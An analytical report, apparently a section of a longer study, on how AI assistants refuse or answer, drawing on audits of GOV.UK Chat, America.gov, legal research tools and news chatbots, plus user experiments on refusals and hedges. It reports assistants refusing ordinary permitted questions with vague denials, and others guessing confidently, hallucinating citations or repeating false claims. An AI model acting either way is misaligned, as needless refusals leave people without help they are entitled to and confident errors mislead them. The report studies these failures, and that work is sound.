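Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told *The Times* that Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". GDS reports that Chat outscored widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but its published list of pilot methods includes no comparison with call-centre staff. Staff can ask for missing details or look up a caller's record, so a fair comparison would have to cover the whole conversation.

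Other testers found similar omissions. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested Chat on common tax questions in May 2026 and published the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Chat gave a full and useful answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But it stated that giving a house to a sister would incur no capital gains tax. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.

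LITRG also told Chat that somebody had a pension of £33,000 and asked whether they had to repay their winter heating payment. Chat answered "No". Repayment is due if total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so another £2,001 from savings or rent would change the answer. Chat suggested checking the threshold later in its response, but a person who read only the first line would have missed it. LITRG thought accuracy on tax was below 90%, though it noted that its sample was much smaller than the government's.

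Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the consumer organisation Which?, had more trouble getting an answer. She asked how to reduce inheritance tax and received replies such as "I cannot give advice" and "I can't answer that". On the third attempt, Chat replied that its response didn't meet the content guidelines because it might be "unclear or misleading" or might amount to professional advice. When Flanagan followed Chat's suggestion to rephrase the question, it refused again.

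This is the general message from the 2024 design record. It covered both misleading drafts and advice, so Flanagan couldn't tell which applied. A clearer question might have helped if the draft was misleading, but rephrasing was probably pointless if it was advice.

Refusing still does less harm than some wrong answers. Which? points out that people who rely on Chat remain liable for any tax they owe and could face a penalty. They are unlikely to avoid a penalty by blaming Chat, because the app repeatedly tells them to check the official guidance. Chat could refuse to recommend a way of reducing inheritance tax and still direct people to the published rules, which would avoid both problems.

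### America.gov: the same question a day later

The United States launched its own government chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports how it answered users who asked whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. On the first day, it replied that official federal assessments had found no fraud on a scale that changed the outcome. On the second day, it replied, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections."

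The chatbot still answered some politically sensitive questions that day. It used official price data to reject President Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever. It was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings to stop the election answers. The White House said only that the site would continue to be updated with accurate and reliable federal information.

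The wording of the refusal suggests a policy but doesn't indicate whether federal records answer the question. The chatbot's reply from the day before shows that they do. But someone who first asked on 30 September and didn't already know about the official findings could have concluded that there were none.

GOV.UK Chat's "I can't answer that" leaves the same uncertainty, even when the reason is an ordinary rule against financial advice. The system could remove this uncertainty by stating separately whether the sources address the question and whether a rule prevents it from answering. If a rule is the only obstacle, the system can still link to the relevant page.

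## Legal and news assistants: errors and non-answers in outside audits

The Government Digital Service publishes accuracy and answer rates for GOV.UK Chat, but vendors of commercial legal assistants had published no benchmark results when researchers from Stanford and Yale began testing their products in 2024. The researchers had to measure coverage and risk themselves, and taking coverage into account changed the ranking of the products.

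### Two legal tools with the same error rate

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at its rival Thomson Reuters had said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* by putting 202 questions to three products. They registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't later pick ones that made a product look bad.

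Eighty questions covered general legal research, including bar exam practice questions. Another 70 had answers that depended on place or date, such as questions about overturned cases, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had a false premise, including one that asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

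The researchers read every response and gave it one of three labels:

- **Accurate:** it is correct, and its main statements cite valid sources that apply to the question.
- **Hallucinated:** it contains a false statement, or cites a source that doesn't support what it is cited for.
- **Incomplete:** it refuses, misses the question, or gives a correct answer without citations.

In the table, the last column divides the hallucinated responses by all those that weren't incomplete.

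| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to fewer than four in ten questions, and nearly half of those answers were hallucinated. A law firm that compared only hallucination rates would still think it as safe as Lexis+ AI. GPT-4 without search hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

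Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, whereas the other two products also search cases and statutes. Many of its refusals may therefore have been correct because its collection lacked the answer. The published rates don't separate correct refusals from false ones, and neither kind is much use to a lawyer who needs an answer.

Of the two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw gives 22 more accurate answers per 100 questions than Ask Practical Law AI, but also 16 more hallucinated ones. If an incomplete answer does no good or harm, Westlaw is the better choice only if the harm from a hallucinated answer is less than about 1.4 times the benefit of an accurate one. A lawyer who might face sanctions for citing a bad case would probably put the harm much higher.

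Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A longer answer has more places for an error, and one error is enough to fail it. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ask Practical Law AI's answers were half as long and it failed about as often when it answered.

### Faithful to an overruled case

Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw often retrieved relevant documents but misinterpreted them, and that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinated responses. One response attributed a rule about loan collateral to the Supreme Court when the Court had held the opposite. A verifier given the Court's opinion would have a fair chance of catching that error.

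Lexis+ AI had more trouble with its sources. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of its hallucinated responses, and legally inapplicable sources to 38%. For example, it described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited a real decision, but left out that the decision had struck the law down. An entailment check could pass this sentence, because the opinion does describe the law. Magesh and colleagues also require the source to be good law, a stricter standard than Rashkin and colleagues set for attribution.

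Some of Westlaw's errors had no citation. One answer included a caveat whose wording appeared only in a case listed among the search results, which a higher court had overruled on that point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after drafting and omits any to overruled cases. If they are right, this check keeps the unreliable sentence but removes the citation that could have warned readers about it.

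### The dispute over Westlaw

The first version of the study didn't cover Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead, which led to a dispute over whether they had tested Westlaw's AI. They point out that Ask Practical Law AI runs on the Westlaw platform and that several law schools describe it as a Westlaw product.

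Thomson Reuters provided access to its Westlaw product after the first results appeared. The product was twice as accurate as Ask Practical Law AI but had nearly twice its hallucination rate. The higher accuracy supports the company's claim that the first test understated what Westlaw could do.

LexisNexis released a new version of its product after the tests and wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This promises that the links lead to real documents. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI gave a wrong answer that still met this standard, because it cited a real case decided by another judge.

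LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the Stanford figures now because they come from older versions of the tools. That is fair, since the rates date from spring 2024 and Magesh and colleagues saw Lexis+ AI's answers change even during their study.

### A later test without the market leaders

In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, and lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing which product had written them. *VLAIR* (2025) reports accuracy of 78% to 81% for the legal products and 80% for ChatGPT on the questions they could answer. On an overall score that also covered citations and presentation, the four products scored 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

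Non-answers were rare:

| Product | Technical failures | Couldn't find the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Alexi | 0 | 2 |
| Counsel Stack | 4 | 0 |
| Midpage | 3 | 8 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 8 |

Even if all 11 of Midpage's non-answers counted as wrong, its accuracy would fall by only four or five points. Vals AI gave some non-answers partial credit, mostly where ChatGPT reported that it couldn't find a judgment and then answered from memory.

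The 65% and 80% results, a year apart, don't show that legal tools improved, because the products were different and Vals AI's questions specified which jurisdiction to search. The Stanford questions were also deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues don't present their rates as an estimate for everyday use.

The Vals AI results also come from a selected group of vendors. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Leaving out weak products raises the average score, much as leaving out refused questions does, but outsiders cannot tell how large the effect is here.

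### Search assistants that seldom decline

In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight search assistants could identify news articles from excerpts. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each assistant an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

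CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, reports that AI assistants gave wrong answers to more than 60% of queries. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT got 134 of its 200 answers wrong, signalled doubt in only 15, and never declined. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) adds that 57% of ChatGPT's answers were completely wrong. Unlike the other assistants, Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

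Declining should have been easy in this task. A tool that could open the article could have checked whether it contained the excerpt and withheld its answer if it didn't. Some publishers block the crawlers that collect web pages for the assistants. The Tow researchers expected the assistants to decline in those cases, but the assistants often guessed.

They also found that paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers and more wrong answers than the free ones, because they declined to answer less often. The article doesn't give the figures needed to tell whether that makes a paid version worse. Suppose a free tool answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 20 right, while the paid version answers 90 and gets 45 right. Wrong answers rise from 30 to 45, but the share of answers that are wrong falls from 60% to 50%. A user who checks every answer would prefer the paid version, but the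 free one might be safer for someone who checks nothing, since it gives fewer wrong answers.

The test is limited because few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt and the researchers ran each query only once per tool. It is good evidence that in February 2025 these products didn't decline to answer when they should have, but poor evidence of how often they misreport the news.

### NewsGuard: no refusals, more false claims

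NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, has tracked refusals for longer. In each round, it picks ten false claims that are spreading online and tests the leading chatbots on each claim with three prompts: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request written as if by someone trying to spread it (Desmarais, 2025, *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*).

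In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), NewsGuard reports that the share of chatbot responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while the share with no answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard calls this a structural trade-off in which chatbots gained web search, stopped declining to answer, and began repeating what they found.

Figures from two intermediate months, June (NewsGuard, 2025) and July (NewsGuard, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025), complicate that account. The last column excludes non-answers.

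| Round | False claim repeated | No answer | Claim debunked | False, among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

When the chatbots answered, the risk of a false claim rose from 26% to 35% over the year, far less than a doubling. Correct debunks also rose, from 51% to 65% of all responses, including refusals. If refusals count as failures, NewsGuard (2025) reports that the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Roughly speaking, of the 31 percentage points that used to be refusals, 17 became false claims and 14 became debunks.

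Refusals and false claims both fell from June to July, so fewer refusals don't automatically bring more errors. NewsGuard also tests different claims every month, and with only ten of them, one that fools every chatbot can move the result by ten points. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers added web access and reduced refusals over the same period. The figures therefore don't show how much each change contributed. To find out, NewsGuard would have to ask the same model the same questions with search on and off, and with different thresholds for declining.

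### The European broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC studied ordinary news answers rather than planted falsehoods. According to Sims's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*, about 45% of responses contained errors, although the chatbots had become more accurate. The BBC had promised a second round after its own first study in early 2025, which The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* describes.

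Two 2025 audits found opposite trends, with accuracy rising on general news and falling on new false claims. This is another reason to doubt that assistants simply traded refusals for errors. Even a falling refusal rate alongside the 45% figure wouldn't prove such a trade, because the models also changed between rounds. The evidence would be stronger if researchers identified the questions that assistants used to decline and checked how newer versions answered them.

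### The 2026 rounds

Later results are better on straightforward questions. In February 2026, researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the same day's BBC reporting in six languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. Accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower in a check with free-form answers.

Most of the remaining errors were the kind a sufficiency gate is meant to stop. In 38.8% of them the chatbot hadn't found relevant material, and in 32.7% it had answered from a source on the same theme with different facts. For example, one model was asked for India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi report gave 7%, but the model found an industry website that gave 10–12% and answered 10%.

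The same researchers then added a small falsehood to some of the questions. Four leading models that had scored 88% to 96% now scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Noticing the falsehood didn't guarantee a correct answer, since Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. The error rate of current products can therefore be 5% or 81%, depending on what people ask.

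NewsGuard's own figure was lower in January 2026. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. In July, NewsGuard worked with the US broadcaster NPR to test six chatbots on 30 questions about propaganda from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. This test left out requests from people trying to spread a claim, so it may have been easier than NewsGuard's usual one.

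These audits each tested assistants at a single point in time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, instead put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from this 2026 benchmark, found that many answers were reliable and that no model repeated the central falsehood in the most sensitive civic questions. However, the chatbots repeatedly gave outdated figures and presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The second fault resembles the missing exclusion in the repair-grant draft.

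Daily repetition also shows that a chatbot's score can depend on the day of the audit, since it may be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists other causes of variation, including the user's location, previous conversation and subscription. A council that buys an assistant under contract, with its own pages as the sources, can't assume that results from the consumer version apply.

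### What counts as a non-answer

The audits also score refusals differently:

| Audit | Treatment of a non-answer |
|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Incomplete, along with correct answers that lack citations |
| Magesh and colleagues, false premises only | Correct, if the reply mentions finding no relevant sources |
| Vals AI | Partial credit is possible if the reply explains the problem |
| Tow Center | A separate category |
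| NewsGuard, Russian claims, 2024 | No misinformation |
| NewsGuard, broader failure rate, 2025 | A failure |

How an audit counts refusals can reverse its conclusion. In NewsGuard's 2024 audit of Russian claims, 570 responses included 245 debunks and 144 refusals, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. The success rate is 68% if refusals count as safe and 43% if they count as failures.

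Neither rule suits every refusal. Declining to write an article that promotes a false claim is reasonable, but NewsGuard's broader rate counts it as a failure. Some refusals have nothing to do with the evidence. Gemini turned down questions in the Tow test because they seemed political, and the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that it often did the same during the 2024 British election. An auditor who combines these political refusals with refusals for lack of evidence will overstate how well Gemini detects when it lacks the evidence to answer.

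A product can also fail to answer without showing any message. In the NPR test, Google showed an AI summary for 27 of the 30 queries, and Microsoft's Bing showed one for fewer than half. Most of the Bing summaries failed to debunk the claim. After NPR sent Microsoft the failed queries, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. An auditor who repeated the test and scored only the summaries that appeared would record fewer errors, even though Bing answered no more queries correctly.

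## Two experiments on how people respond to refusals

Audits count refusals but don't track what users do next. An adviser who gets no answer about repair grants may open the council's page, phone the grants team, or ask a chatbot that answers everything. If most advisers ask the chatbot, refusing improves the accuracy figures of the council's system but doesn't protect residents.

Two experiments from 2026 cover part of this problem. One measured how satisfied people are with refusals compared with true and false answers. The other tested whether people still take a system's advice after it has withheld some of it. Both follow earlier work on how a system should express uncertainty.

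### Hedges and brief denials

A system can express doubt and still give an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any sources they liked. One group had no AI system. The other three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. In one of these groups, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The third group's answers expressed no doubt.

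Compared with that last group, people who saw first-person doubt had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The effects of impersonal doubt were weaker and not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because people followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still followed some.

The software placed the hedges at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Relying less on a system that is wrong half the time helps, whatever the reason. If the system were right nine times in ten, random hedges could make people reject more true answers than false ones. The experiment is good evidence that first-person wording makes people more careful, but a developer still has to put the hedges on the doubtful answers.

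Strong hedges can have almost the same effect as a refusal. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 88% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm sure it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the gap between 88% and 4% is far too large to be noise. In design guidance that uses first-person hedges as an example, Microsoft warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their actual users.

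*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denying a user's request, in one study of technical limits and another of policy restrictions. The brief style stated only that the system couldn't help. The factual style added a reason, the diverting style offered related help, and the opinionated style stressed that the request was inappropriate. Participants found the brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked the diverting ones.

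GOV.UK Chat's "I can't answer that" is a brief denial. If an adviser asks how long a repair grant takes to pay out, a diverting reply could say that the council's page doesn't give payment times, then provide the closing date and maximum grant. This stays within the source, unlike a reply that notes the missing information and then adds a guess.

### True answers, false answers and refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with prewritten answers that appeared on screen as if an AI system were typing them. The questions came from TruthfulQA, the question set on which GopherCite quoted the Red Bull slogan. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a short true answer to each question and then a believable false one. One false answer was that lawyers can sometimes bend the truth to protect their clients.

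Nahar and colleagues divided the participants into five groups. One never saw a refusal, two saw two refusals each, and two saw four. The basic refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question", or the same with "I am". For one group at each frequency, the system added that it couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5:

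| Responses shown | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 true, 9 false | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| 8 true, 8 false, 2 refusals | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 8 true, 8 false, 2 refusals with reasons | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 7 true, 7 false, 4 refusals | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 7 true, 7 false, 4 refusals with reasons | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Every group that saw refusals preferred false answers to refusals by more than a point. Participants also rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones (about 3.1 compared with 3.9). Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depends on more than perceived accuracy and that people value a definite response.

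That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that people would rather have an answer they know to be false. An accuracy rating of 3.1 is the middle of the scale, and participants didn't learn until the end that some answers were deliberately false, so many probably half believed them. The question "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?" also put refusals at a disadvantage, since a refusal contains no answer. When later asked whether they would rather get some answer than none, participants were neutral on average.

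Participants in the experiment also didn't have to act on the answers they read. A resident who missed a grant because an answer gave a false deadline would probably rate that answer much lower afterwards.

### When a reason helps

Adding a reason clearly raised satisfaction with rare refusals, from 1.23 to 1.91, but it stayed well below satisfaction with false answers. When people saw four refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 wasn't significant. The two gains differed significantly, so the benefit of a reason seems to have depended on how many refusals people saw.

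Repetition may explain part of the effect, along with the number of refusals. People who saw two refusals read each reason once, while those who saw four read each reason twice. Nahar and colleagues used stock reasons, assigned without regard to the question, and seeing them twice may have made this more obvious. Reasons that name the missing fact, as CERTIFY's do, would differ each time and might stay useful for longer, but the experiment didn't test any that specific.

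Giving reasons may also have had a benefit that ratings of single responses didn't capture. In an exploratory analysis, people who had seen reasons held a less negative view of AI refusals in general at the end of the session, and this effect didn't depend significantly on how many refusals they had seen.

The low-refusal groups are probably the better comparison for a public service, because their refusal rate of 11% (two in 18) is close to the 12% of in-scope questions that GOV.UK Chat doesn't answer. But a resident who asks several questions about a subject the website barely covers could get four refusals in a row, even if the service's average refusal rate is low.

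### Why the other answers gained no credit

Nahar and colleagues tested whether refusing some questions makes a system's other answers more believable, as admitting to not knowing something can for a person. Participants rated both true and false answers as no more accurate when the system sometimes refused than when it always answered, and they didn't think the system was more confident in those answers.

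Participants were right not to give the system extra credit for refusing. Refusals replaced true and false answers equally, so half the remaining answers were false in every group. A useful gate would refuse more false answers than true ones. If four refusals had all replaced false answers, nine of the 14 remaining answers (64%) would have been true. The experiment can't show whether people would notice that improvement.

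It does show that refusing isn't enough to make a system look careful. This is good for users, because otherwise a developer could make a poor system more convincing by having it refuse at random. If a system's refusals make its remaining answers more reliable, the operator will have to tell people so, with figures for risk and coverage.

Refusals didn't do much harm to participants' opinion of the system either. At the end, participants rated it on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and the five groups' average ratings didn't differ significantly. The system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher than the others on average, with a margin of error of about 0.19 points.

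People who strongly disliked uncertainty were an exception, rating the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They were also somewhat worse at spotting mistakes, rating true answers only 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 for people who tolerated uncertainty well.

### What a model would learn from these ratings

Developers often train models on human ratings or on choices between responses. If a developer used satisfaction ratings like those in the table, even a perfect verifier would look harmful. With the published averages, if it replaced two of the nine false answers with refusals that gave a reason, mean satisfaction over the 18 responses would fall from 3.38 to 3.26, although the system would make fewer errors.

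The same averages show what a model would learn about guessing. If an answer has probability *p* of being true, its expected rating is

3.78*p* + 2.97(1 − *p*)

This is 2.97 even when the answer is certain to be false, so it always exceeds the 1.91 for a refusal with a reason. A model that maximised these ratings would never refuse. Satisfaction ratings therefore create a stronger incentive to guess than the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise, which give both a wrong answer and a refusal zero.

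A developer could correct for this by deducting points from answers that a fact-checker finds false. The deduction would have to be about 2.9 points, almost three quarters of the range between the lowest and highest ratings, to make refusal the better choice whenever an answer is less than 50% likely to be true.

Nahar and colleagues didn't train a model, and their participants never compared a refusal with a false answer to the same question. Paid raters can also work differently from ordinary users; GopherCite's raters, for instance, had to judge whether a quotation supported the answer. The danger of discouraging refusals is greatest when a developer learns directly from users' reactions to single responses. Ratings of a whole conversation might discourage refusals less, since the groups' overall opinions of the system hardly differed.

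### Withholding advice at random

Besides satisfaction, it matters to a council whether an adviser keeps listening to a system after it refuses. If the adviser stops, even good later answers will be wasted. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether withholding some advice changes how people treat the rest.

Their 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions. Every decision had four or five options, two of which were good. In one decision, participants had $5,000 to invest for at least three to five years, and the good options were a low-fee stock index fund and a mixture of funds with a little cryptocurrency. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice if there was any, and then kept or changed their choice. They never learned whether their final choice was a good one.

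The experiment had three stages:

1. For the first two decisions, everyone received suitable advice.
2. Over the next four, the selective system withheld its advice on two decisions chosen at random and displayed "No advice available." For the comparison group, the system recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen on two random decisions.
3. For the last two, both systems recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen. Wolczynski and colleagues counted the advice as accepted if the participant switched to it.

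The instructions also differed. People with the selective system read that it offered recommendations "only when they would be highly valuable to you". The comparison group read that its system would give advice on every decision. Both descriptions presented the policy as a sensible design choice.

Wolczynski and colleagues deliberately had the selective system withhold advice at random instead of following the policy that the instructions announced. All the advice was sound in both groups, so any difference in acceptance had to come from the announcement and the experience of missing advice, not from better recommendations. A council couldn't honestly tell advisers that its system answers only when the sources are sufficient unless the system worked that way.

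### Opposite effects on two groups

Before the experiment, participants rated their own financial skills. Wolczynski and colleagues called the 115 people with the highest ratings "experts", though nobody checked their qualifications. These are the results for the last two decisions:

| Participants | Accepted advice, always given | Accepted advice, sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
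| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of withholding advice differed significantly between the two groups, which was the comparison the study was designed to test. The fall of 5.3 points among the others wasn't significant, so it only weakly suggests that less confident people react badly. In the simplest model, the published standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.07 for the experts' rise of 15.1 points alone, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

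The result also depends on where Wolczynski and colleagues drew the line between experts and others. It held and grew larger when they counted fewer people as experts, but the difference between the groups was no longer significant when they counted more. Actual skill didn't predict the effect, which suggests that it depends on how good people think they are.

An exploratory analysis suggests that selectively withholding advice prevented a decline in acceptance. The analysis covers only decisions where an expert's first choice was poor, so following the advice would have helped. Over the session, experts' acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% with constant advice and rose from 60.6% to 67.2% with the selective system. The difference between the two groups at the end was significant, but neither group's change over time was.

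Greater acceptance has to be set against the cost of the missing advice. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often participants ended up with a good option over all eight decisions:

| Participants | Advice always given | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 84% | 85% |
| Others | 92% | 87% |

The experts lost some useful advice earlier but accepted more advice later, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The others did worse. A real system should have a better balance of gains and losses, because it would try to withhold bad advice, whereas this one could only withhold good advice. The estimate is still a reason to avoid false refusals, which most harm the people who rely most on the system.

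### Did withholding advice save effort?

Wolczynski and colleagues propose that confident people tire of comparing the AI's views with their own, and that withholding some advice gives them a rest. In a final questionnaire, experts who used the selective system reported less mental effort in dealing with the AI than experts who used the other system (2.14 out of 5 compared with 2.64). The other participants averaged 2.81 with either system. The difference between the two groups was significant.

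However, reduced effort seems to explain only a small part of the change. In the researchers' own analysis, it accounted for about 2.3 percentage points of the 15.1-point rise in experts' acceptance. In addition, participants reported their effort after the last decision, so people who had accepted the advice may have remembered the task as easier. Wolczynski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it.

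Another possibility is that people were irritated by a system that kept disagreeing with them. Over the first six decisions, the AI disagreed with people in the comparison group 3.05 times on average, but only 1.02 times with people who used the selective system. The design caused this difference, because when the selective system would have withheld advice, the comparison system recommended a different option, even to people who had already chosen well.

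Wolczynski and colleagues looked for signs of irritation and found none. Among the 55 experts who always received advice, those who faced more disagreement weren't less likely to accept advice later. But the estimate is so imprecise that two extra disagreements could account for the entire gap between the systems. A comparison group that received ordinary advice throughout would have tested this better.

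Experts with the selective system also didn't report significantly more confidence in its recommendations, although the instructions described them as "high-confidence, high-value input". Nahar and colleagues likewise found that withholding some answers didn't make the remaining ones look more reliable.

Both results need care when applied to a council's drafting system. The participants in the finance experiment already had an answer when the advice arrived, but an adviser who asks about payment times usually doesn't. The finding therefore applies better to a system that comments on drafts than to one that answers questions. A confident adviser might take more notice of a system that comments on three of a draft's twenty sentences than of one that comments on all twenty.

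### Showing a blocked sentence

When a verifier blocks one sentence in a draft, the system has to show the reader something in its place. Suppose it blocks "Payment takes about six weeks" in the repair-grant draft. It could show the adviser any of these:

| Display | What the adviser sees |
|---|---|
| Silent removal | The rest of the paragraph, with no sign of a gap |
| Short marker | [..] |
| Gap with a reason | [Sentence removed: the council's page doesn't give payment times.] |
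| Vaguer wording | Payment takes some time. |
| Marked sentence | Payment takes about six weeks. (highlighted in orange) |

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) came closest to testing these options against one another. In the study, 148 people answered questions using AI-generated biographies that contained some false details. One version left the text unchanged, another highlighted the false details in orange, and a third highlighted the true details in blue. A fourth replaced the false details with "[..]", and a fifth replaced them with vaguer wording, such as "another country in the 1950s" for "Paris in 1950".

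Participants trusted the system more when it removed the false details or made them vague, and they didn't think the answers were worse. Do and Geyer take this as support for hiding doubtful content. They also cite earlier research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people wondered why an AI system was highlighting its own mistakes and thought it shouldn't show them.

The experiment favoured hiding because people labelled the false details and the researchers corrected the vague wording by hand, so the system didn't delete true statements by mistake. A real verifier does, and most of the sentences it blocks in a good draft may be sound. Readers can still use a sound sentence if it is highlighted, but not if it is deleted. If the system deletes sound sentences, readers' higher trust in the shortened text would be partly misplaced.

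Vaguer wording has another drawback in a grounded system, where it works only if the source supports the weaker claim. "Payment takes some time" is almost certainly true, but it isn't on the council's page, so it fails the same test as the original sentence.

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) tested how explaining an answer's gaps affects people's trust in it. People saw pairs of answers from a RAG system, one written from good sources and the other from partial sources or from the model's memory. They chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after reading an explanation of each. Depending on the question, the explanation listed the sources, linked each statement to a source, or described how much of the topic the answer covered. The explanation of the weaker answer described its fault, for instance by naming a missing subject.

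People trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 cases, they switched from the weaker answer to the better one. Links from statements to sources produced 27 of those switches, lists of sources 23, and notes on coverage 19. The explanations were always accurate, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a verifier is wrong. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 60% of the judgements.

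Even with the explanations, people did not prefer the better answer in 135 comparisons. Some liked the weaker one because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others ignored sources on matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film. A note about a missing payment time may therefore have little effect if the rest of the paragraph is fluent and useful.

Nobody appears to have compared silent removal, a gap with a reason and a marked sentence in a single experiment. Do and Geyer discussed silent removal and a gap labelled "[text removed due to uncertainty]" in design interviews with only six people. Most preferred the marker "[..]" because it showed that something was missing without distracting them. Nahar and colleagues studied the effect of giving reasons for whole refusals, but readers may react differently to a gap in an otherwise complete answer.

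Until somebody runs that experiment, the choice has to depend on the reader. For staff who can open the source, it is probably best to show the marked sentence beside the relevant passage, because they can restore sound sentences that the verifier blocked by mistake. Chu and colleagues found that a passage that contradicts the sentence is especially useful. A resident is less likely to check and may remember "six weeks" despite the orange highlight, so replacing the sentence with a specific reason and a link seems safer.

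Silent removal is hard to justify for either reader. It gives the adviser no reason to look for the missing payment time, and it hides the verifier's mistakes from the people who could report them. A proper test would include some of those mistakes and measure both whether advisers give residents the right information and how much the advisers trust the system.
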